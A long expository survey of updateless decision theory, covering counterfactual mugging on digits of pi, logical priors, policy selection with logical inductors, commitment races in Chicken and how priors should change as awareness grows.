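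Suppose Omega computes the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. An agent who hasn't computed the digit and has no reason to favour either parity gives each a probability of 0.5, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it did with the coin. The digit is 8. Once the agent knows this, paying is a certain loss of $100.

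With a coin, the agent can say that the toss might have gone the other way, but the digit could not have been odd, so the $10,000 was never available. According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, an agent who can easily compute the digit is in much the same position as someone asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. The post calls this startling, but argues that a self-endorsing agent seems to have to pay anyway.

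*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) compares a "stupid" agent that can't compute the digit with a "smart" one that finds it obvious. It seems the stupid agent should pay and the smart one should refuse, but if the stupid agent has to write the smart agent's program, it will write one that pays. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, traces this conflict to what each agent cares about. The stupid agent gives weight to both parities and will accept a loss under one for a gain under the other. The smart agent gives no weight to the parity it has ruled out, so it behaves as if it had different goals.

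Wei Dai had raised the same problem as a bargain between two agents, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. The millionth digit of pi has put the first agent in control of a universe where it can either make 10¹⁰ paperclips or hand over control and let the other make 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had gone the other way, their positions would have been reversed. Before computing the digit, the first agent would have agreed that whoever got control should hand it over, since a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is far better than a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. Now that it knows the digit, handing over control would leave it with no paperclips.

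### A late insight and an early commitment

An agent who follows UDT, and who extends it to logical facts, can know the digit and still pay. It reasons as follows:

1. It sets aside the digit and everything it has inferred from the digit.
2. It compares policies using the probabilities that remain, and finds that paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing.
3. It brings the digit back, sees that the digit is even, and does what the better policy prescribes for an even digit, which is to pay.

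The agent may never have thought about such bets before Omega appeared, in which case it made no commitment. It acts on the commitment it would have made if it had considered them before computing the digit.

Suppose a woman computes the digit in March, first reads about UDT in June and meets Omega in July. Her reasoning seems to run backwards because she learns the argument for paying after she learns the digit, but uses it as if it had guided a choice she made in February. But her reasoning doesn't change the past. The digit was always even, she promised nothing in February, and Omega is asking for money because of the digit. In July she works out which policy her February beliefs supported, much as an accountant who corrects February's books in July learns what the February total should have been.

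We can describe her reasoning without mentioning time if we treat logical time as only an order of dependence, in which a result comes after the results used to calculate it. Someone solving the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 can find x first and use it to find y, or the reverse, but neither number exists before the other. In Omega's bet, the woman's policy depends on her prior and the terms of the bet, and her act depends on that policy and the digit. The policy therefore comes before any use of the digit in this order, although she computed the digit months before she thought about policies. Her reasoning looks backward only if we expect the order of dependence to match the order of events in time.

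But a calculation can often be done in more than one order, as with the two equations. In such cases, "earlier in logical time" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method of calculation. A person who wants to act as she would have chosen "early on" therefore has to specify what counts as early.

This matters for choosing a decision theory. In July the woman imagines someone who understands UDT but doesn't know the digit. She was never in that state of mind, since she knew neither in February and both by June. She therefore has to decide which parts of her present understanding to imagine her February self having. If she includes only the argument for UDT, she pays. If she also includes the discovery that Omega nearly always asks about even digits, she refuses. If she includes nothing, her earlier self may not understand the bet.

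Her earlier self also needs a decision theory. Suppose Omega predicted her behaviour from a scan it made in January. If she followed CDT in February, she would think that committing to pay couldn't affect the scan, so she would value it at

0.5 × (−$100) = −$50

and wouldn't commit. If she followed EDT, she would treat her commitment as news about what the scan had revealed, and would value it at $4,950. Asking what she would have committed to therefore doesn't settle which theory is right, because the answer depends on which theory she would have used.

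### An unlimited reflector already knows the digit

A person who has reflected without limit has computed every digit of pi that Omega might ask about, but an agent who doesn't know the digit can still use her judgment as a guide. Suppose the agent can commit to paying before Omega makes its prediction, and wants to act as the reflector would approve, as in Christiano's proposal. The reflector scores the commitment at 10,000 if the digit is odd and at −100 if it is even. The agent considers odd and even equally likely, so the expected score is 4,950 and it commits.

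The conflict begins when the agent knows the digit too and has made no commitment. A reflector who uses everything she knows scores paying at −100 and refusing at zero, but if she sets the digit aside, she scores paying at 4,950. Her reflection could be flawless either way. So even if everyone's reflection converged on the same facts and arguments, "the verdict of idealised reflection" would be ambiguous until someone specified which facts the reflector should set aside.

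Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that letting her learn everything and then decide for herself which facts to use only moves the problem up a level. If she uses the digit in making that decision, she sees that setting it aside would cost $100, so she doesn't set it aside. Omega can predict this, so she wouldn't have received the $10,000 if the digit had been odd. Judged without knowing the digit, this way of deciding has an expected value of zero, the same as refusing. If she instead decides without using the digit, she sets it aside and pays, but then someone has already told her to ignore the digit when deciding whether to ignore it.

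Replying to Soto, Yudkowsky objected to any suggestion that an updateless agent should be afraid to learn things. In his view, such an agent learns freely and reacts to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepts this, but says the past self still has to decide which facts its later acts should depend on. For example, it might want the agent to use the digit when someone offers an ordinary bet at even odds, but to ignore it when Omega asks for $100. The line between using a fact and ignoring it falls in different places for different priors, and Soto doesn't think any rule could draw it correctly for all of them.

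One commenter proposed a simple rule of updating on the results of computations but not on observations. Under this rule, the reflector pays when Omega tosses a coin and refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi. An agent following it never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The commenter accepted that the agent would lose some money to bets on digits, but thought such bets would be rare. Soto replied that there may be no sharp distinction between the two kinds of information, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, who attacked the division between truths of logic and truths about the world.

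A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* gives an example that makes the division look less natural. Someone locks a fact about the world in a safe whose combination is the solution to a mathematical problem. Until a person solves the problem, her ignorance of the contents feels just like her ignorance of the solution. If the safe held the result of Omega's coin toss, the proposed rule would still give an answer, because looking inside the safe is an observation. So the example doesn't refute the rule, but it is hard to see why she should pay when the safe holds the result of the toss and refuse when Omega bets on the combination.

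### What Omega changes when it imagines the other parity

If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do if the digit were even. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call such logically impossible suppositions counterpossibles and argue that decision theory needs an account of them. One reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* thought the bet wasn't well defined for an agent who checks the digit, because if the digit is odd, the agent would find that it is odd.

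How Omega handles this can change which agents do best. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) considers an agent who already knows the digit when it chooses a policy. If the digit is even, the agent refuses to pay. If the digit is odd, it adopts the policy of paying whenever it seems to see an even digit, which costs nothing because this will happen only in Omega's imagination. Suppose Omega shows the imagined agent an even digit but leaves its calculations alone. The agent notices that the digit is wrong, concludes that it is imaginary and pays. With the prizes used here, the average over the two parities is

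0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $5,000

which is $50 better than paying in both cases. But if Omega also alters the calculations, the imagined agent believes that the digit really is even and refuses, so the average falls to zero.

Two agents that reach the same conclusions could therefore get different amounts of money because Omega finds it harder to tamper with one agent's calculations. *Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that the problem is unfair, since it rewards agents for how they think. Demski's definition of a decision problem, which doesn't let the outcome depend on an agent's code, would exclude this problem too.

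One reader suggested a more precise Omega that looks for the shortest proof of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and the shortest proof of "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and believes whichever statement has the shorter proof. When the digit is odd, both statements are provable, because anything follows from a false supposition. The comparison is still informative if working out what the agent does is much easier than computing the digit. If the digit is easy to compute, a short proof that it is odd gives short proofs of both statements, and the comparison may have little to do with how the agent decides.

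*Doubts about Updatelessness* also shows when an agent should learn more before choosing a policy. Suppose Omega uses two bits, each 0 or 1. The first is equally likely to be either, and the second matches it 75% of the time. Omega takes $1 if the second bit is 0, and gives $2 if it is 1 and the agent would have paid. An agent who always pays averages $0.50. If it can look at the first bit before choosing a policy, its options are:

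| First bit | Value of the policy of paying | Better policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25 | Pay |
| 0 | 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25 | Refuse |

Looking raises the agent's average to $0.625 because Omega keeps the first bit the same when it imagines a different second bit. If Omega also changed the first bit, the agent might do better to choose before looking. The agent should therefore take account of everything except what Omega changes.

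This would tell the reflector which facts to set aside, regardless of how long she has been thinking. But a digit of pi is hard to separate from the rest of mathematics. Many formulas and programs produce the same digit, so Omega would have to change their results too, along with everything that follows from them. In practice, Omega would change some calculations and leave others alone, and the reflector would have to know which.

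The agent should also consider how Omega chose the question. If Omega knows the digits and asks only about even ones, an agent who pays will always lose. Another reader imagined an Omega that chooses which digit to ask about for reasons unrelated to the digit's value, such as how many fingers people have. He said that if he could verify this, he would treat the result as random even for the tenth digit, which is easy to compute. However, the agent's probabilities would then be based on Omega's method instead of its own ignorance about pi. Demski objected to a similar suggestion on the grounds that self-endorsement comes from choosing policies by one's own prior. An agent that borrowed Omega's beliefs might give up $10 in the real world for $1,000,000 in a world it had thought incredibly unlikely.

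### Gains in every case and gains on average

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski (2018) separates problems like the mugging from a less controversial group. His example from the second group is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and can work out what the predictor guessed. If the agent does this first and then picks the better act, it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this without a detailed simulation, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that settles on one-boxing before using its knowledge of the guess gets $1,000,000.

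Demski calls this "all-upside" updatelessness, because the agent who makes the choice also receives the gain. Counterfactual mugging requires "mixed-upside" updatelessness, because the agent who pays loses $100 and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes in. Whether paying is better overall depends on the prior, whereas one-boxing in Agent Simulates Predictor is better whatever probabilities the agent assigns.

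A commenter thought that the gains go to a different possible self in both problems. An agent who has worked out that the opaque box is empty doesn't fill it by one-boxing. But if the predictor is accurate, an agent who would one-box even then never faces an empty box, whereas an agent who pays Omega is still in the situation where it has paid. Demski agreed, and described the difference by which situations a policy rules out. An all-upside policy replaces a bad situation with a better one, while a mixed-upside policy is a gamble.

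This distinction reduces the conflict with idealised reflection. A reflector who knows every digit of pi can still see that one-boxers do better in Agent Simulates Predictor, so she can recommend being a one-boxer without pretending not to know anything she knows. She has to set facts aside only for mixed-upside problems.

One could therefore settle for a theory that handles only the all-upside cases. Another commenter replied that such a theory wouldn't be self-endorsing, since its followers would want a successor that pays Omega. Demski thought that self-endorsement might be incompatible with logical uncertainty, in which case researchers would have to give it up or find another way to get its benefits. He later said that he still used the distinction but it hadn't yet led to significant results.

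### Choosing a policy with an early market

Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* tries to handle both types at once using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by simulating a market. The market sells tickets that pay $1 if a sentence is true, and the price of a ticket is the sentence's probability. The traders are computer programs that look for patterns. The algorithm sets prices so that no sufficiently fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Early on, a ticket for "the 10,000th digit of pi is even" might cost about 50 cents. Once some traders have had time to compute the digit, the price approaches $1.

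Let P_n be the prices after the market has run for n steps, and let f(n) be some smaller number of steps. In policy selection, the agent uses P_f(n) to pick a policy, which is a program that takes the later prices P_n and returns an act. The agent then runs the market for the full n steps and performs the act that the policy returns.

Suppose n is 1,000,000 and f(n) is the square root of n, which is 1,000. If the market needs 50,000 steps to find the digit, the policy of paying still looks worth about $4,950 at step 1,000. The agent adopts this policy, learns the digit and pays. If the market needs only 500 steps, the agent already knows the digit is even by the time it picks a policy, so it refuses. It could use a slower-growing f, such as the base-2 logarithm, and pick its policy at about step 20, but prices at that step may be so inaccurate that it can't tell what the bet is. Demski describes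 choosing f as a trade-off, in which an agent that accepts bets on easier digits must also take crazier possibilities seriously.

An earlier model had no good way to represent this uncertainty. In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, one reader modelled an agent that faces a bet on a digit that only a long proof can settle. The agent searches only for short proofs about what each act leads to, and it pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. It can't rule out that the digit is easy to compute, and if someone could easily prove that the digit was odd, Omega would reward every agent, including those who refuse. Demski answered that a logical inductor could learn from experience that a digit was probably hard to compute, even if it couldn't prove this.

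Policy selection also handles Agent Simulates Predictor if the agent picks its policy early enough for the predictor to follow the calculation. But Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it doesn't explain how to choose f.

The problem is harder when the agent learns gradually. Demski gives the example of a bet on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should use. Suppose Omega picks a random 100-digit number and asks the agent for $100 if it isn't prime. If it is prime, Omega gives the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid had the number not been prime. Paying is the better policy if the probability that the number is prime exceeds about 1%.

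| What the agent has taken into account | Probability of a prime | Value of the policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about primes | 50% | $4,950 |
| How rare 100-digit primes are | 0.4% | −$56 |
| Also that 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide this number | 1.9% | $92 |
| A complete test, which finds that it isn't prime | 0% | −$100 |

The recommendation changes three times as the agent learns more, and nothing in the example marks one row as the right place to stop.

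A commenter on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* asked why the agent shouldn't use an even earlier stage of the market to decide how to use the early stage. Soto replied that extra levels can help in particular cases, but that the earliest stage will still make silly decisions. He thinks the general problem is unsolvable. Picking a policy too early just means using too little information, and picking it too late means using too much, so an agent could find the right moment only if it already knew what information to use.

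Demski also describes a problem called Troll Bridge, which policy selection probably fails however slowly f grows. His agent occasionally tries a policy at random to learn its results. A troll destroys a bridge if the agent crosses it as one of these experiments, but crossing on purpose is safe. If the agent could prove that crossing is bad, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would destroy the bridge. So the agent can prove that if crossing is provably bad, then it is bad. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing is bad, and it stops crossing on purpose. As long as f keeps growing, the early market will eventually have time to find this argument. Demski hadn't checked the proof in detail, and one commenter doubted it.

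### Thin logical priors

An agent could avoid choosing a stopping point if its prior incorporated logical facts only when the agent explicitly supplied them. Benson-Tilsen calls this a thin logical prior, and finding one is the open problem named in his title. The agent could compute such a prior ever more precisely without it coming to favour worlds where, say, the 10,000th digit of pi is even. But the prior would also have to describe the consequences of different policies and let the agent benefit from long calculations.

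A logical inductor doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose an agent gives one enough information to define pi, then asks about an extremely distant digit. At first the probability is near 50%, but once the market has run long enough, it is near 0% or 100%, even though the agent has added no information. The traders have computed the digit "behind the scenes", as Benson-Tilsen puts it. The agent can't undo this by asking what the price would have been if the calculation had come out differently, because the market doesn't provide a reasonable answer to that question. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an attempt to build an updateless agent from a similar algorithm. It failed because the agent was updateless about which logical theory it was in, but not about the results of computations.

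Benson-Tilsen distinguishes a thin prior from a "small" one, which is a finite state of belief that the agent computes once and uses to choose all its later calculations. Small priors are much easier to find. An agent with a small prior would probably endorse itself, but only in the trivial sense that, like Son-of-CDT, it always does whatever looked best at one moment. Knowing that it endorses itself doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave.

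A thin prior could include some logical facts from the start. The agent would refuse bets on those facts without conflict, because it was never ignorant of them. Someone would still have to decide which facts to include, and the woman who met Omega in July faced much the same decision about her February self. Benson-Tilsen suspects that what makes a thin prior good may depend partly on human judgement, in which case mathematics alone wouldn't identify the right one. A commenter agreed, but thought there should at least be a prior that wasn't actively bad.

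### Deferring to the latest ignorant self

UDT 1.01, an attempt to extend UDT to agents that learn things they hadn't planned for, starts from an argument for thinking longer before choosing. Let V_now(a) be the agent's present estimate of how good act a is, and V_later(a) the estimate it will have after more thought. If the agent waits, it will pick the act with the highest later estimate, which is at least as high as the later estimate of any particular act. So for every act a,

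E_now[max V_later] ≥ E_now[V_later(a)]

where E_now is the agent's present expectation. Suppose also that committing to an act now is no better than the agent expects that act to look later:

V_now(a) ≤ E_now[V_later(a)]

Then waiting is at least as good as committing to any act now.

The second condition fails in Omega's bet. Committing to pay is worth $4,950 before the agent computes the digit, but an agent who waits and finds that the digit is even will see only a $100 loss and refuse to pay. Omega foresees this, so waiting is worth nothing. The condition can also fail if an opponent can see a commitment but can't predict a later choice, or if the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong in a predictable way.

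UDT 1.01 deals with these exceptions by using different beliefs for different effects of an act. The agent uses its current beliefs for effects on its own future. When an act affects cases that didn't happen, such as Omega's payment if the digit had been odd, the agent uses the beliefs of its latest past self that didn't know which case was real. It uses the latest such self because an earlier one would have preferred to wait and commit with more information. The agent can override these past judgements if keeping to them turns out to matter much less than its other concerns. In Omega's bet, the latest self that didn't know the digit gave each parity a probability of 50%, so the agent pays.

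This rule is more principled than an arbitrary function f, because the cut-off depends on when the agent learned the fact. It works well for a digit that the agent learns all at once. For the 100-digit number, though, the agent's last uncertain self might have almost finished the test. If that self gave the number a one-in-a-million chance of being prime, it would have valued the policy of paying at about −$99.99. The agent would therefore refuse, although the bet looked worth $4,950 when the agent knew nothing about primes. The agent could consult a less certain self instead, but UDT 1.01 has no rule for how uncertain that self should be.

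## Commitments made before all the possibilities are known

An agent who sets aside the parity of a digit of pi knows what she is ignoring. But in most real decisions, she also has to act before she has thought of every possibility that matters, and she can't have given a probability to one she hadn't thought of. Coming to conceive of a new possibility is called awareness growth. It differs from ordinary learning, in which the agent finds out whether a possibility she already had in mind is true. Awareness growth is a problem for anyone who keeps to the policy that looked best earlier, because the earlier comparison may have left out something important. The agent could think for longer before committing, but other agents can make her worse off for waiting.

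### Why an agent might commit before thinking

In the game of Chicken, two players each choose whether to yield or insist. Suppose a player's payoffs are:

| | The other yields | The other insists |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 3 | 1 |
| Insist | 4 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the other player yields, insisting is worth 4p and yielding is worth

3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

so insisting is better when p is above one half. At p = 0.6, insisting is worth 2.4 and yielding 2.2.

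A player who visibly commits to insisting can change p. Her opponent then gets 1 from yielding and 0 from insisting, so he yields and she gets 4. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo on what he calls the commitment races problem. Agents who care about consequences have a reason to commit as soon as possible, because their commitments can influence anyone who is learning about them. They also have a reason to think first, but the fear of coming second makes them commit sooner than they otherwise would.

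Deciding whether to commit now or keep thinking can itself be a game of Chicken. If only one player commits now, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both commit, both get 0, and if both keep thinking and agree to yield, each gets 3. Committing now is therefore better for a player who believes her opponent is probably still thinking, but she must form this belief before she has thought much herself.

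Thinking can be risky even if nobody has announced a commitment. Soto describes a player who has only vague opinions about her opponent and worries more thought will show her that he is going to insist. She would then want to yield, and an opponent who foresaw this would have a reason to insist. So she immediately commits to insisting and hopes he will work this out and yield. If he reasons the same way, both insist and get 0.

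One commenter suggested that a player who finds her opponent already committed to insisting should insist often enough herself to make him regret it. If she insists with probability r, he averages 4 × (1 − r), which is less than the 3 he would have got from mutual yielding once r exceeds 25%. She then averages less than 0.75, though she could get 1 by yielding. Her policy may deter opponents who can foresee it, but not those who will insist regardless. Soto adds that the opponent may have a different idea of what is fair, and may punish her for acting on hers.

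### Reconsidering the commitment

Suppose the agent commits to insisting because she thinks there is a 60% chance that her opponent will yield. She has assumed that all opponents adapt to their circumstances. Then it occurs to her that some opponents might never yield. She decides that she should have given this kind of opponent a probability of one third from the start, and she still thinks that 60% of the others would yield. The chance that her opponent yields is now

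2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4

so insisting is worth 1.6 and yielding 1.8. She wouldn't have committed if she had thought of this earlier.

Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways for an updateless agent to respond to a possibility she had not conceived of when she committed. A closed-minded agent ignores the possibility and keeps to her plan. An open-minded agent works out the prior she should have had when she first committed, given everything she can now conceive of. She then switches to the best policy according to that prior, among those consistent with what she has already done. Macé and colleagues developed the idea because they worry that early AI systems might make catastrophic commitments before they have thought of the relevant possibilities.

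Revising a prior in this way differs from Bayesian updating, which redistributes the probabilities an agent already has when evidence rules something out. If an agent was certain that every opponent was adaptable, updating can't lead her to assign any probability to one who never yields. The open-minded agent also chooses her policy without updating on what she has observed since she committed, as Macé and colleagues' "crazy predictor" example shows.

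In this example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and they crash. A normal predictor foresees her policy perfectly and swerves if she would respond to a dare by daring. A crazy predictor always dares. Alice has thought only of normal predictors, so she plans to dare whatever the predictor does and expects to get 0. But the predictor dares, and she then thinks of crazy predictors for the first time.

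| Alice's response to a dare | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average if 5% are crazy | Average if 50% are crazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better policy if her revised prior gives crazy predictors a probability above 10%. If she instead updated on the dare in front of her, she would swerve whatever her prior, since daring now means a certain crash. But with a prior of 5%, an open-minded Alice dares and crashes. Anyone who thinks it absurd to take the box with the bomb will probably object to this too.

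A predictor who is "crazy" in this sense may still be rational. For example, he may have committed to daring because of a principle of fairness that Alice has never considered.

Another problem with closed-mindedness is that it sometimes gives no advice. If the agent discovers a rule that makes her planned act impossible, she can't carry on with the plan.

### Whether revision invites exploitation

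If Alice's revised prior for crazy predictors is 50%, she swerves once she has thought of them. A normal predictor can foresee this and dare in order to make her think of crazy predictors. She then gets −1 against him, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0.

Macé and colleagues consider a version of open-mindedness in which the agent doesn't revise her policy if doing so would let someone exploit her like this. In this game, she would always dare, which averages −5 by her revised prior. They prefer the exploitable version, which averages −1. They also show that an agent sometimes has to choose between following the policy that is best by her revised prior and avoiding exploitation.

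A commenter objected that being able to revoke a commitment makes it less valuable in Chicken. If Alice suspects that she has overlooked something, she can allow for this when she first decides whether to commit. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) lend this some support in *Beyond Uncertainty*, where they argue that people can expect their awareness to grow without knowing how, especially in novel or complex situations.

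But allowing for unknown possibilities requires a view about what they are like. Suppose the player who commits at 60% reserves a probability k for kinds of opponent she hasn't thought of. If she assumes that half of them yield, the overall chance of yielding is

0.6 × (1 − k) + 0.5 × k = 0.6 − 0.1k

and she still commits unless k is 1. If she assumes that none of them yield, she refuses to commit once k exceeds one sixth. Defenders of open-mindedness replied to the commenter that reserving some probability could prevent some bad commitments, but the agent would still need to know what to do when a specific possibility occurred to her.

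Kokotajlo thought the commitment race would start again. Someone who knew that an agent was open-minded could threaten her. The threat would make her aware of opponents like him, and she would give in. The defenders answered that she gives in only if she would have wanted to had she known about such opponents from the beginning. Others therefore have an incentive to tell her only about things she would have wanted to know.

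This is a good answer if the threat only makes Alice aware of a possibility. But she may find it hard to keep the threat from influencing her prior. Suppose she would have given crazy predictors a 5% probability if she had read about them in a book, but gives them 50% because someone has just dared. She is then treating the dare as evidence, and an opponent can make her swerve when her own principles tell her to dare.

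### Keeping a commitment or using new information

An agent who always responds to what she learns can avoid a crash, but others can influence her by choosing what to show her. If she settles her policy early instead, she keeps her bargaining power but may act on a mistake forever. Soto thinks open-mindedness balances these risks but doesn't remove them. He compares an agent who commits early to a gambler who stakes everything on the bet with the highest average winnings. More cautious gamblers tend to survive longer, and the same might be true of agents who update. But they might also lose most of their resources to others who exploit them, and Soto doesn't know which effect would be larger.

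Demski defends open-mindedness with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega tosses the coin only once but returns every week on the same terms. The coin has landed heads, so each week Omega asks for another $100. An agent who follows UDT pays forever, because each week's payment is still worth $4,950 as judged from before the toss. After two years she has paid $10,400 for the sake of the case where the coin landed tails, which didn't happen.

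Some readers saw nothing wrong with this. One compared it to a single mugging in which Omega asks for payment in instalments. Demski accepted that the example would persuade only people who already had doubts about paying, and thought another example was stronger.

In that example, the agent's prior gives some probability to being born in a world ruled by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega on Earth. Suppose this probability is 1% and the reward is R. Refusing is then the better policy for a single mugging if

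0.01 × R > 0.99 × $4,950

or if R is more than $490,050. A follower of UDT therefore refuses Omega because of the lizards, even after she has learned that she is on Earth. A commenter pointed out that other imaginary lizards might reward the opposite policy. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he doubted that everything would cancel out. An agent needs a broad prior in order to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior contains many strange possibilities like this one.

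Another commenter objected that UDT can already learn, because a policy can make the agent's acts depend on what she observes. Suppose an AI system thinks rainbows and puppies are equally likely to be the right thing to make, and will find out which is right before it acts. Making rainbows is worth 100 if they are right, and making puppies is worth 90 if they are right. Making whichever turns out to be right averages 95, while always making rainbows averages 50, so UDT recommends learning.

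Demski replied that, under each hypothesis, what the system does in the world where the other hypothesis is true might also have value. Always making rainbows would then be worth 200 if the rainbow hypothesis is right and nothing if the puppy hypothesis is right, for an average of 100. Making whichever is right in each world would still average 95, so the best policy would be to ignore what the system had learned.

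Demski's main argument for revising priors is that people don't know exactly which prior they endorse. Someone who had to give an AI system a prior, and was unsure between two, would want the system to find out which was better and then use it, instead of compromising between them forever. He thinks people are in the same position when they choose a prior for themselves. Under a condition he calls eventual learning, an agent applies UDT from beliefs that gradually catch up with her evidence. She may pay Omega for a while, but eventually she takes account of how the coin landed and stops. Demski uses this condition to show what UDT can lack, and doesn't claim that rationality requires eventual learning.

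He also suggests treating the two results of the coin as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent starts with $500 and Omega will come five times. One standard solution to bargaining problems, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, maximises the product of the parties' gains, measured here from a baseline of no money.

| Times she would pay | Money on heads | Money on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
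| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The bargain is to pay twice, whereas maximising the average means paying all five times. Demski offers this only as a rough illustration. Soto objected that an agent who pays on some visits and refuses on others still has to choose between the two benefits on each visit, because she can't both use and ignore her knowledge of the coin.

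Wyeth is more critical of UDT in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. Bayesian arguments show that people with inconsistent beliefs may accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. But consistent beliefs can still be wrong. An agent who updates can usually recover from a bad prior, provided it isn't too bad. UDT extends this demand for consistency to the agent's choices over time, so she must follow the commitments her mistaken earlier self would have made.

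How serious this is depends on how far back she has to go, and the updateless decision theorists Wyeth spoke to did not agree on that. In the strongest version, she goes back to before she existed, when she would have known only what she could work out about the universe by pure reason. If she is also updateless about logic, she might follow a bad strategy forever because she was once wrong about mathematics.

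Wyeth's alternative is an agent who uses EDT and everything she currently knows to choose a policy for the future. She should do well in the Newcomb-like problems she foresees. He suggests that people who argue about decision theory may already do something similar when they use what they know about the world to decide which policies would make the best agent. But if the agent can modify herself without restriction from the moment she exists, she may make permanent changes when she knows least. The player who commits at 60% has the same problem, because she also uses everything she knows at the time. Wyeth thinks a carefully constructed prior might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is well informed, but he doesn't have one to propose.

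### The prior she should have had

To be open-minded, an agent must be able to say which prior she should have had, and Macé and colleagues leave this to a separate theory. They would like her to have general principles that assign a prior to any set of possibilities, but different principles can give opposite advice. Alice swerves if she assigns 50% each to normal and crazy predictors, but she might keep daring if she considers how predictors come to be the way they are and concludes that crazy ones are rare.

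The best-known rule for awareness growth is reverse Bayesianism, proposed by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø. It requires the agent to preserve the ratios between the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities she already had in mind. Suppose the player thought of her opponent as either an adaptable person who would yield or an adaptable person who would insist, with probabilities in the ratio 60 to 40. She can then give a third possibility, an opponent who never yields, any probability w, as long as she divides the rest in the same ratio. The chance of yielding becomes 0.6 × (1 − w). She abandons her commitment if w is more than one sixth, but the rule doesn't determine w.

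Suppose instead that she had considered only two possibilities, "he yields" and "he insists". An opponent who never yields is then one kind of opponent who insists, so preserving the ratio keeps the chance of yielding at 60%. The rule now forbids the revision to 40%, although only her description of the possibilities has changed.

The rule also fails in ordinary cases. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house after she said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and aren't just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for him. He now thinks an affair is less likely relative to warm friendship. Reverse Bayesianism would keep that ratio the same, but he isn't irrational to change it. Similarly, thinking of opponents who never yield could lead the player to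 reconsider how often adaptable people yield. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that any general rule can determine which old beliefs people should keep, because there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that a new possibility affects and the rest.

One might hope to find a better rule by extending the arguments for Bayesian updating. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, tries this with six such arguments and gets three different results:

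- **Two arguments impose no constraint.** They compare plans for responding to whatever the agent might learn, using her present probabilities. She can list the evidence she might receive, but she can't list the possibilities she hasn't conceived of, because listing one would mean conceiving of it.
- **Two require her present probability to be a weighted average of those she plans to have later.** A player at 60% could plan to move to 40% if she thinks of stubborn opponents and to 80% if she thinks of timid ones. But she could equally well plan to move to 10% and 90%, so almost any revision fits some acceptable plan.
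- **Two require her to keep all her old probabilities when a new possibility subdivides an old one.** They impose no constraint when the possibility is entirely new. Pettigrew thinks the requirement is too strict, since someone who had divided her probability equally between three political views might reasonably divide it between four after learning that one view has two forms.

Pettigrew concludes that a prior has authority over a person only while she still sees the world through it. A new possibility can make her step back from her prior, typically because she realises she would have started with different probabilities if she had known about it. This is close to what Macé and colleagues ask of an open-minded agent. But Pettigrew is describing what tends to happen, and he thinks no norm determines when a prior should lose its authority.

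He does give a reason for some revision when the new possibility is outside everything the agent had considered. If the player keeps all her probability on adaptable opponents after realising that there may be another kind, she will accept a set of bets that could lose her money and can't win her any. She can avoid this by assigning a probability of either 1% or one third to opponents who never yield, but she keeps her commitment at 1% and abandons it at one third.
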